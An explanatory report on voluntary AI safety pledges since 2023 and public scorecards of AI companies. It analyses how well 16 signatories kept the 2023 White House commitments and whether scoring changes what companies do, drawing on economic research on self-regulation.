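# Voluntary AI safety commitments: whether companies keep them and whether public scorecards bring others in

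## AI safety pledges, public scorecards and how each is judged

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies about how they will test, protect and release their most capable systems. A company that breaks one faces no legal penalty. Governments have gathered most of these promises since 2023, at the White House and at international summits. Researchers and advocacy groups publish scorecards that grade or rank companies on their safety practices, and some of these scorecards assess companies against what they promised.

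In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of nine companies. Five of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published and updated fuller safety frameworks, the documents in which a company explains how it will test its strongest models for severe risks and what it will do about them. But all of these except xAI had also weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models came close to specified danger points. Counting published frameworks would therefore show progress at those four companies but miss the weakened or dropped promises.

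Whether companies keep their promises is a separate question from whether publishing who keeps them changes what companies do, especially companies that never signed. A scorer can record a broken promise accurately and still have no influence on whether the company corrects it.

### The main pledges since 2023

| Date | Pledge | Who asked for it | Signatories | What they promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
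| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Biden administration | 7 at first, 15 by September 2023, 16 from July 2024 | Eight promises, among them to test models, guard them against theft and report publicly on their limits |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | UK and South Korean governments | 16 at first, more by February 2025 | To publish a safety framework with thresholds, and to hold back models whose risks stay above them |
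| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | European Commission | More than 20 by August 2025 | To follow set practices on transparency, copyright and severe risks, as a way of meeting duties in EU law |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | Indian government | At least 11 | To publish aggregate data on how people use AI, and to test models in more languages and cultures |
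| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Trump administration | 6 | To set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee |

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, lists seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), eight more that followed in September, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The signatories said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI, but the companies' promises stayed in place.

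The promise became more specific in Seoul, where the British and South Korean governments secured it from 16 companies, including firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* summarises the central commitment, which was that each company would publish the thresholds at which it would regard a risk as intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the update note on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

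Companies choose whether to sign the EU Code of Practice, but unlike the other pledges, it is based on legal duties. These duties come from the EU's AI Act, which applies to companies whether or not they sign.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how the summits moved from discussing existential risks at Bletchley Park in 2023 to focusing on AI's real-world impact by the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The New Delhi summit produced a company pledge, and The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) lists eleven firms behind it, four of them Indian (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket). Neither of the pledge's two promises deals with severe risks. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, who complained that child safety, national security and loss of control had all been discussed informally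 but left out of the official outcome. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who sits on the institute's grading panel, said it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all.

Six companies signed the accord of 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it is one page long and that Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories left room for later legislation, writing that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. Officials and the companies set dates for some of the steps in December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers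 of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The table omits one further scheme because outsiders cannot read its terms and so cannot score companies against them. In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others about voluntary government review of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones of the day. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that officials kept the rules private.

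### Safety frameworks, system cards and outside evaluators

A safety framework is a set of if-then rules that a company writes for itself before it knows what its next model can do. For the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the company names a threshold (say, that the model gives a novice substantial practical help), describes the tests it will run to find out whether a model has reached it, and lists the safeguards it will then require. Under the Seoul terms, it must also state that it will stop if the safeguards fall short. Because each company picks its own threshold, two firms can both honour the Seoul promise while tolerating very different amounts of risk, and a firm that raises its threshold before a model reaches it has not violated the text of its own framework.

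A system card, or model card, is the report a developer publishes with a particular model. It covers the tests the developer ran, the limits it found and the safeguards it applied. The framework contains the company's general rules, and the card may or may not show how the company applied them to that model. Companies write these cards themselves, but scorers rely heavily on them because they are often the only public account of what happened before a release.

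A third-party evaluator is an outside body that tests the models or checks the company's safety practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that developers still do much of their own testing. How much an evaluator adds depends on who chooses it, how much access it gets and whether it may publish what it finds. The 2026 accord requires an outside auditor or evaluator but sets no common auditor or testing method, so a shallow inspection could satisfy it as well as a deep one.

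### Joining, reporting, complying and being safer

People who discuss these pledges often confuse four things. A company joins when it signs a pledge. It reports when it tells outsiders something about its conduct, for instance by publishing a framework or answering a scorer's questionnaire. It complies when it does what it promised. The pledge makes the world safer only if the chance of harm is lower than it would have been had nobody made the pledge.

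Any of these can occur without the next. A company might join the Seoul commitments and never publish a framework. It might publish an excellent framework but release a model without running the tests. It might run every test, pass, and still release something dangerous because the tests missed the danger or the threshold was too high. The reverse is also possible. A company that signed nothing may have tested its models thoroughly for years, and a company that complies fully may not say so publicly.

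The categories overlap when the promised act is itself a report. The Seoul signatories agreed, among other things, to publish a framework, so a published framework is evidence that a company kept that part of the pledge, but not evidence about the harder part, the promise to hold back a model. The New Delhi commitments are an extreme case, since a company could keep both promises in full, by publishing usage statistics and testing in dozens of languages, without changing the risk of a catastrophe.

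Reactions to the September 2026 accord show how quickly people treat joining as something more. Basu reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said that day that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and one of the signatories, told reporters that it was only "a start". At that point the companies had only joined, and it was too early to judge anything beyond that.

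### What a scorer can see

Scorers rely mostly on what companies choose to disclose. When Wang and colleagues graded the 16 signatories of the 2023 White House commitments, they accepted only material that a company had itself released by 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly for fairness, so that each company would control its own score. A company earned a point if the researchers found documents showing it had taken a given action, and zero if the documents were too thin or there were none.

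So a score of zero can mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and they had good reasons not to disclose their work on some of the others. A company that explains in detail how it protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) may help someone steal them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that companies sometimes remove old documents or bury them deep in their websites. Scores may also be too high, because a company can overstate how good its practices are and outsiders can't check.

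The Future of Life Institute draws on a wider range of evidence, including news articles, research papers and a survey it sends to the companies. That helps, but a survey answer is still a company's description of itself. Because the scores rely on disclosure, the easiest way for a company to improve its grade is to publish what it already does. A rising score may then reflect more reporting with no change in practices. Greater openness has some value because it lets others check and criticise what companies do, but making systems safer would achieve more.

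### What counts as keeping a promise

Many of the promises are too vague to judge clearly whether a company has kept them. In the seventh White House commitment, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children, but it is unclear how many staff would make a team "empowered". Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, worded as closely as possible to the original, and judged every company on each one, making 480 judgements in all. Narrow questions leave less room for a scorer's opinion, but the researchers acknowledge that a token effort that just qualifies earns the same point as a serious programme.

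It can be hard to tell which models a promise covers. The July 2023 text applied to models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, and it listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. On a strict reading, a company whose next model was slightly less powerful than GPT-4 had promised nothing about it. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best existing model.

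The Future of Life Institute leaves more to judgement and is open about it. Seven experts read the evidence on 37 indicators and give each area a letter grade, using whatever weights they think right, and the institute averages the results. Unlike yes-or-no scoring, this method can take quality into account. But the results depend on who the experts are, so a reader can accept the panel's findings of fact and still disagree with the grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long argued for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral, a French company that releases its models for others to modify, told Axios that the method penalises this approach.

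### What a score says about cause

Even if a scorer had full access to every company and every promise were precise, the score would only describe conduct on a certain date. It would not show whether the pledge influenced that conduct. The main obstacle to determining this is a selection effect, a difference between members and non-members that existed before anyone joined.

Suppose a government asks ten AI companies to promise outside testing before every release. Five are already careful and average 70 out of 100 on some measure of safety practice, while the other five average 30. The careful five sign because the promise would require almost no change from them, and the others decline. A year later, a scorer grades all ten for the first time and finds that signatories average 75 and the others 35. The government cites the 40-point gap as evidence that its pledge works, but the gap was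 the same size before anyone signed.

But they were 40 points ahead before anybody signed. Both groups gained five points over the year, perhaps because large customers had begun to ask about safety. The estimate that allows for this subtracts the outsiders' change from the signatories' change:

(75 − 70) − (35 − 30) = 0

On these figures, the pledge had no effect. The calculation requires scores from before the pledge and a comparison group that did not sign. It also rests on the assumption that, without the pledge, both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount. If the companies that signed were more careful and would have improved faster anyway, a positive result would overstate the pledge's effect.

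Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed the 2023 commitments, and scored each one once, after it had signed. Their results therefore can't show how signatories compared with their earlier selves or with companies that didn't sign. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, as did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI. This could be because the pledge worked and early signers had longer to act on it, or because the companies with the most developed safety programmes signed first. The researchers ask for future pledges to require disclosures that would show whether companies changed their behaviour because of them.

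Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of these problems, and the four editions of the Future of Life Institute's index published since November 2024 make this possible. But other things also change between editions. The institute itself links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union, so the law may explain improvements that a reader would otherwise attribute to the pledges or the index.

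Scorecards raise a further difficulty that pledges do not. The institute's stated purpose is "creating reputational pressure", and it applies that pressure to both signatories and outsiders. If both groups respond, the gap between them need not widen, and comparing them would miss the effect. The right comparison would be with similar companies that nobody grades, but few of the leading developers remain ungraded. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already having an impact in companies' internal discussions. He may well be right, but he was describing private conversations about his own institute's product, and he did not identify a decision that any company made differently.

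## Why a company might join or keep a promise that nobody can enforce

Internal discussions like those Tegmark described change a company's decision only if someone there has a reason to spend money or time on the promise, or fears what outsiders will do if the company breaks it. Arguments for voluntary pledges rely on four such reasons: a moral appeal, the company's reputation, its standing among similar companies, and the hope of avoiding a law. Each reason depends on different people, so if one fails to make a pledge work, another still may.

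### Moral suasion

Moral suasion is an appeal to do what is right, without reward or penalty. Trump relied on it when he called the September 2026 accord "morally binding". The appeal works only if it is accepted by both the people who control a company's budget and the staff who would have to delay a launch to finish a test. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, allows that such restraint may last in some firms, particularly private ones with few owners, because those owners may be willing to give up returns for the general good. Managers who answer to many outside shareholders probably have less freedom to make that sacrifice.

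In *Moral Suasion and Economic Incentives*, Ito, Ida and Tanaka (2018) measured how long an appeal keeps working by studying household electricity use in the Kyoto area of Japan. They wrote to all 40,710 residential customers in one district, offering a free meter and about $240 for taking part, and randomly divided the final 691 households into three groups. A control group of 153 received only the equipment and the payment. Another 154 also received a message the day before each very hot or very cold weekday, asking them to use less electricity during the next day's peak hours. The other 384 received notice that the price in those hours would rise from about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour to 65, 85 or 105 cents.

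The summer of 2012 had 15 such days, which the researchers grouped into five rounds of three. The appeal cut peak use by 8% compared with the control group in the first round, by about 3% in the second, which was too small to distinguish from chance, and by close to zero after that. The higher prices cut use by about 15% on average over the summer and by 12% in the last round. The researchers started again after a break of about three months. The appeal again cut use by 8% at first and faded just as quickly, while the effect of the prices stayed near 15% or above through seven rounds. After the messages and prices stopped, only the households that had faced higher prices kept using less than the control group.

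The Kyoto households may be a poor guide to companies. Appeals would probably have less effect on a company, because holding back a product is a much bigger sacrifice than cutting peak electricity use for three hours, and an AI company that delays a model may lose customers to a rival. Ito and colleagues also warn that their volunteers may have responded more strongly than other households would. But the effect on a company might last longer. The households had promised nothing and had to make the effort again on each hot day, whereas a company that accepts an appeal once can hire a safety team and give it a budget, and the team may keep working long after the enthusiasm has gone. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how fast a company's commitment fades, but the results are a reason not to read much into good conduct in the first weeks after a signing ceremony.

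### Reputation

Reputational pressure works only if people who learn of a broken promise respond in ways that hurt the company. Customers might cancel contracts, recruits turn down offers, investors hold back money, or politicians withdraw their goodwill. If a bank learns that its AI supplier skipped a promised test but renews the contract because the model is the best available, it has put no pressure on the supplier.

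Making a promise can increase what a company stands to lose. In *Greenwash*, an economic study of how firms publicise their environmental record, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) observe that activists react more angrily to firms that claim to be virtuous and fall short than to those that never made the claim. The oil company BP publicised its efforts against global warming, and activists denounced it at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg. Exxon, for years one of the loudest sceptics about climate change, drew less attention from activists. The risk of a backlash gives companies a reason to keep the promises they have made, but it also discourages them from making any.

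Different audiences may also want different things from a company. University of Michigan's *Brownwashing* describes research on electric utilities that understated their environmental progress. Utilities with low profits were more likely to do this in deregulated states, where market pressures were stronger. Lyon, the researcher, explains that green initiatives often cost money and the market may penalise them. Growing utilities, and those that needed a regulator's approval for new projects, were more likely to exaggerate their progress. An AI company could have the same problem with a promise to pause, which may reassure legislators but worry investors.

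Even when an audience reacts, the company may respond by changing only what it publishes. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, the major oil companies on average doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental issues, according to a study that Lyon and Maxwell cite. The additional reporting does not necessarily mean that the companies made their tankers safer.

### Peer comparison

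A ranking can also influence managers who dislike seeing their company below its rivals. This could work even if the scorer sent the results privately to the chief executives, but managers have to accept the ranking as fair. A company like Mistral, which thinks the Future of Life Institute's method penalises its approach, can dismiss a low grade more easily than a company that accepts the criteria. And the company ranked first has no rival to catch up with, even if its own grade is poor.

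Ito and colleagues cite research in which American households used only about 1% less energy after receiving reports comparing their use with their peers'. Managers may care more about such comparisons, since their pay and careers can depend on how their company compares with others. Studies of rated and unrated companies test this more directly.

### Heading off a law

A company may also restrain itself to avoid legislation. For this to happen, citizens or politicians must be able to pass a law, and companies must expect them to pass one and believe that good behaviour will make that less likely.

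*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) starts from the fact that political action takes citizens' time and money. As an invented example, suppose a law would be worth 10 to citizens and a campaign to pass it would cost them 6. They would campaign, for a net gain of 4. If companies voluntarily provide 5 of the 10, the law would add only another 5, which is less than the campaign would cost, so citizens don't campaign. Both sides can gain from this, because citizens get 5 instead of 4 and the companies avoid the stricter law. But if the companies provide nothing and citizens believe they have provided the 5, citizens don't campaign and get nothing. This is one reason it matters whether a scorecard detects broken promises.

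Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies released less toxic pollution where conservation groups had more members, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation. This supports their argument, but those places may also have more customers and employees who care about pollution, so companies' concern for their reputation could explain some of the effect.

A voluntary agreement may also be a sign that there is no serious threat of a law. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) argues that governments may turn to such agreements, which are weak tools, when political opposition makes environmental taxes impossible. The 2026 accord could fit either account. Its text allows for later legislation, which companies might want to prevent. But Trump had resisted calls for new AI safety rules and, as Mascellino reports, told journalists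 that AI firms should police themselves. A company that expects no federal law has little reason to restrain itself to prevent one.

### Free riding and rivals outside the pledge

If the industry avoids a law, every company benefits, including those that did nothing. Companies can therefore free ride, which means benefiting from others' restraint, or from a scheme's good reputation, without doing their share. A company can do this by staying out and letting the signatories reassure the public, or by signing, taking credit for the pledge and skipping the work. If enough companies do this, the restraint that was supposed to prevent the law never happens.

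Keeping the pledge is also a bigger disadvantage when some rivals haven't signed it, because they can get ahead while signatories spend time on safety. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this as a race between two developers. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which reduce its payoff and slow it down, or skips them. The first to finish wins a large prize, which the two share if they finish together. Skipping precautions risks a disaster that destroys everything the developer gained.

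In the values they use for their illustrations, a careless developer works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one, precautions cost 1 per round, the market is worth 4 per round, and the prize is 10,000 in a race that takes a careful developer 100 rounds. If carelessness has a 60% chance of ending in disaster, their formulas give these average payoffs per round:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
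|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 51 | 0.6 |
| Company is careless | 61 | 31 |

In the model, two careful companies get a payoff of 51 each, and two careless ones get 31 each. But each company does better by being careless, whatever the other does. A careful company's payoff falls from 51 to 0.6 when its rival is careless, because the rival finishes first and takes the prize. The real fall is probably smaller, since the model gives the careful company no share of the prize even if the winner's product ends in disaster. It is still plausible that a careful company loses out to a careless rival, and this explains why a company might keep a promise only as long as its rivals keep theirs.

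Han and colleagues then let developers promise each other to be careful. Only those who promised can be punished for carelessness, and the punishment slows them down. They simulate a population of developers who tend to copy whoever is doing best. When the risk is high enough that the group would be better off if developers were careful, but not high enough for individual developers to choose to be, carelessness is less common with these promises than with punishment alone in most of the settings they try. This is partly because developers who promise take precautions only with a partner who has also promised. They are careless against an outsider, who therefore gains no advantage by refusing to promise.

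This result gives less support to real AI pledges than the paper's title suggests. Signatories of the pledges made since 2023 have no agreed way to slow down a company that cheats, and in the model cheaters can survive when punishing them hurts the punisher too much. The model also counts a disaster only as a loss to the developer that caused it. If an unsafe system could harm millions of bystanders, a rule that makes signatories careless whenever they face an outsider looks much worse. Laboratory experiments on pledge-and-review study free riding with real participants, who announce contributions and can then compare what everyone gave.

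### How a scorecard could drive signatories away

A simple example with invented numbers shows how publicizing broken promises could affect a company's decision to sign. A company gains 5 in goodwill by joining a pledge and loses 10 by complying with it. If it joins and cheats, and outsiders find out, it loses 20. If it stays out, it neither gains nor loses anything.

Suppose first that outsiders discover 20% of breaches. A company that cheats then expects to lose 20% of 20, or 4, so joining and cheating is worth 5 − 4 = +1. Joining and complying is worth 5 − 10 = −5, and staying out is worth 0, so the company joins and cheats. Now suppose somebody publishes a scorecard of the signatories, which raises the chance of discovery to 80%. Cheating is now worth 5 − 16 = −11, and complying is still worth −5, so the company stays out, or leaves if it has already joined. Finally, suppose the scorecard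 also covers companies that never signed, and a bad grade lowers their payoff by 8. Staying out is now worth −8, which is worse than complying, so the company joins and complies.

| | Stay out | Join and comply | Join and cheat | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scorecard, 20% of breaches discovered | 0 | −5 | +1 | Join and cheat |
| Scorecard of signatories, 80% discovered | 0 | −5 | −11 | Stay out |
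| Scorecard of signatories and outsiders, 80% discovered | −8 | −5 | −11 | Join and comply |

Some companies have done something close to joining and cheating. Between 1995 and 2003, electric utilities in a voluntary US Department of Energy programme reported reductions in their greenhouse gas emissions while their actual emissions rose, according to research that Lyon and Maxwell describe. Utilities outside the programme reduced their emissions. The participants broke no rule, because the programme let them report successful projects and leave out their total emissions.

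With a single company, the signatories-only scorecard just drives it away. With several companies whose costs differ, it can raise the compliance rate while lowering participation. Suppose compliance costs four companies 2, 4.5, 10 and 15. Without a scorecard, all four join but only the one with the lowest cost complies, so the compliance rate is 25%. With a scorecard that covers only signatories, the company with a cost of 4.5 starts to comply and the two with higher costs leave. The compliance rate among signatories rises to 100%, although only one company has improved its conduct. If the scorecard also covers non-signatories, the company with a cost of 10 joins and complies too, while the one with a cost of 15 still stays out.

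So anyone who grades only signatories should report how many companies left or declined to join, as well as how many complied. But some of the example's assumptions may be wrong for AI companies.

This example assumes that complying costs more than joining brings, and that a scorecard doesn't change this. If a good grade made customers trust a company more, the goodwill might rise from 5 to 12, and complying would bring a net gain of 2 even without a penalty for outsiders. But careless rivals could push the cost of complying well above 10.

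It also assumes that a company can leave without penalty. In practice, a company that withdraws just after a scorecard appears may look as if it has something to hide. If the penalty for leaving were greater than 5, the company would stay and comply. The danger of driving companies away is therefore probably greater for a new pledge than for one the main companies have already signed.

The penalty for outsiders is perhaps the most doubtful number. It has to be greater than 5 to persuade the company to join, and at 3 the company would accept the bad grade and stay out. Customers, investors or politicians would have to punish a company for failing to do something it never promised, and the contrast between BP and Exxon suggests that activists, at least, care more about hypocrisy.

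The last assumption is that the scorer discovers 80% of breaches whatever the company does. But companies can respond to scrutiny by disclosing less. Deadlines can help, because anyone can check whether a company has announced an auditor by a certain day. CNA reports that signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026.

Lyon and Maxwell use a formal model to show when penalties for selective reporting can make a company publish less. In the model, a company has two activities, each of which may turn out well or badly for the environment, and its managers may or may not know the results yet. Activists punish a company that publishes a good result and hides a bad one. Suppose the managers know that one activity went well and the other badly. If outsiders already expected the company to do well, it gains little from the good news and is hurt by the bad news,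 so heavier penalties can lead it to publish nothing. A company that outsiders expected to do badly has more to gain from the good result and less to lose from the bad one, so the same penalties push it towards publishing both. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* (2026) makes a related argument, extending the theory of voluntary disclosure to explain why companies with strong sustainability records might deliberately say little about them.

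A scorer can discourage silence by treating it as failure, as Wang and colleagues did when they gave no points for missing documents. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, silence protects a company only while outsiders think its managers may not know the test results. A pledge could therefore also discourage silence by requiring every signatory to run the same tests before a release. Outsiders would then know that the results existed, and would have reason to suspect that a company that published nothing had failed.

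## The 2023 White House commitments: a score for each of 16 companies

The Biden administration did not set up a way to monitor the promises it collected from AI companies in 2023, so Wang and colleagues had to decide what would count as keeping each one. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined the seven original signatories that September, and Apple joined in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence. All 16 companies made essentially the same eight promises, although their businesses differ widely; for example, OpenAI builds frontier models but Palantir does not, as far as the researchers could tell.

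The table lists the eight promises, the number of yes-or-no indicators the study used for each, and the average score of the 16 companies.

| Promise | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Have staff and outsiders attack the models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Share information on risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 3 | 23% or 17% |
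| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can and can't do, and on their risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society, including bias and privacy | 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges and educate the public | 3 | 35% |

### From a promise to a yes-or-no question

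For example, Wang and colleagues divided the third promise, on model weights, into three indicators. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, and the text lists three things this involves, each of which became an indicator. The same passage appears in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for the September signatories, and in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*.

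| Wording of the promise | What earned the point | Companies that showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep weights "in an appropriately secure environment" | Protection specific to the weights, beyond general cloud security | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Set up "a robust insider threat detection program" | A programme that covers the company's models or AI services | Anthropic |
| Limit access to "those whose job function requires it" | Limits on access to the weights themselves, not just to data or code | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

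The scoring was strict. Cohere said that only employees who needed access to its cloud infrastructure had it, but it got no point because access to cloud infrastructure is not the same as access to model weights. IBM sells this kind of protection to clients, but it also got no point because it did not clearly disclose using it for its own models.

The researchers collected model cards, blog posts, technical reports and policies, ran an automated search for every pair of company and indicator, and reviewed the results by hand. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship at the end of 2024, which was o1 for OpenAI and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic. This was a practical choice, but the July text covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier, so a company could argue that some low scores concern products its promise never covered.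 For Palantir and Scale AI, the researchers scored software platforms, AIP and Donovan respectively.

Two of the researchers scored all 480 pairs separately and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. They call this substantial agreement, but if both had answered yes or no at random, with yes about half the time (close to the final share), they would have agreed on about half the pairs. Their result was roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. All four authors settled the other 117 pairs by discussion, and they say the promises' vague wording was a main cause of the disagreements.

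### The scores

| Company | Signed | Points out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 25 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 24 | 80.0% |
| Google | July 2023 | 23 | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 22 | 73.3% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 20 | 66.7% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 20 | 66.7% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 16 | 53.3% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 15 | 50.0% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 15 | 50.0% |
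| Palantir | September 2023 | 14 (or 11) | 46.7% (or 36.7%) |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 13 | 43.3% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 12 (or 11) | 40.0% (or 36.7%) |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 11 | 36.7% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 11 | 36.7% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 11 | 36.7% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 4 | 13.3% |

The published averages differ slightly. The peer-reviewed version of the paper gives 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results, while a longer version by Wang and colleagues gives 52% and 52.3%. The company scores listed in the peer-reviewed text add up to 252 points out of 480, or 52.5%, while the full grid of answers in the longer version adds up to 256, or 53.3%. The four-point difference comes from two companies. Palantir has three points on weight security in the grid that are missing from its listed score, and Scale AI has a point for sharing information with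 other companies, which contradicts the researchers' notes on Scale AI.

None of this changes the overall pattern of scores, but small differences between companies mean little. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, and OpenAI leads Anthropic by only one indicator. The text of the longer version gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft the same score, 83.3%, but its grid gives them different scores.

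The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September signatories 44.6%. The July group had longer to publish documents, but both groups had more than 15 months, and Wang and colleagues think the July group probably scored higher because its business already fitted the promises better. Apple, which signed later, had less than six months.

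These two comparisons are nearly the same, because all six forum members signed in July and only one other company, Inflection, signed then. Inflection scored below the September average, so the study offers no evidence that early signers behaved better once forum membership is taken into account. Membership also earned points directly, because the researchers accepted it as proof that a company shared information with other companies and belonged to a body that shares information on risks. Without those two indicators, the gap between members and non-members falls from about 34 percentage points to about 30.

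All 16 companies reported what their models could do. Such disclosure helps to sell a product, and the researchers attribute the result to market forces. Only five companies published safety evaluations that met the standard. IBM and Nvidia published evaluations but lost the point because they reported no results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for every risk named in the commitments. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

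The scorers were stricter when a promise was specific. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point because it didn't show that they covered the risks listed in the promise. The promise to protect children is so vague that Meta earned the point by partnering with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

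### Points for promises that did not apply

Marking AI-generated content has the highest average score in the study, 92%, but that figure is inflated because eight of the 16 companies made no image or audio models and the researchers gave them the full four points by default. The other eight still averaged about 84%, so this remains the best-documented promise. Apple was the only company to score no points. It had said it intended to label AI-generated images but gave no evidence that it had started.

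The same practice explains the two figures for weight security. Palantir gets all three points in the grid because it was not a frontier developer, which brings the total for the 16 companies to 11 out of 48, or 22.9%. Without those points, the total is 8 out of 48, or 16.7%. The peer-reviewed paper uses 22.9% in its results and 17% in its abstract. It also states that eleven companies scored zero, which is true only if Palantir is one of them. Leaving Palantir out gives 8 out of 45, or 17.8%, which is probably the fairest figure.

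Removing these 35 default points, and the questions they belong to, lowers the overall score from 53.3% to 49.7%. Most companies' scores change modestly, but Palantir's falls from 14 out of 30 to 7 out of 23 because half of its points came from promises that did not apply to it.

### Secrecy and the meaning of a zero

Companies can reasonably answer that they say little about weight security to avoid helping thieves. Some also can't publish what they have told a government or another company without that party's consent.

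Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company earned each of the three points, so others could disclose more without putting their weights at risk. This is partly convincing. Anthropic earned its point on insider threats by indicating in its safety framework that it had a programme to address them, which seems unlikely to help anyone steal a model. But a statement safe enough to publish may also have too little detail to verify. An evaluator with confidential access could check a company's claims better than someone relying on a public document.

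A zero is more informative for the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws. Companies do this through bug bounties, which pay people for finding problems and are of little use if nobody knows about them. Eight companies scored zero. The researchers found this especially surprising because companies have every reason to advertise such schemes, so missing documents probably mean a missing or very limited programme.

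### What changed after the signing

The study has no baseline from before the signing, and there are signs that much of the conduct it scored was not new. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a note published by the law firm WilmerHale days after the first signing, described red-teaming as something many AI companies already did. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* suggested that the companies might already be following most of the guidelines. If so, a company could have earned a high score without changing anything.

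In July 2024, on the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each promise, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found that companies had taken steps on red-teaming and watermarking and had invested in safety research, but found less evidence on information sharing, bug bounties and public reporting. The Benton Institute's summary of her article, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), calls the progress welcome but says it's unclear what the commitments had changed. Her findings generally agree with the later scores, but they are less independent than they look because her evidence came largely from the companies' own answers.

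Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, from about the same time, relied more on critics. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety efforts, said most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, the bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which get round a model's safeguards. He also found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested whether their models could copy themselves, a risk the commitments name. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be considered a precursor to self-copying. Wang and colleagues also gave neither company the point for covering all the listed risks.

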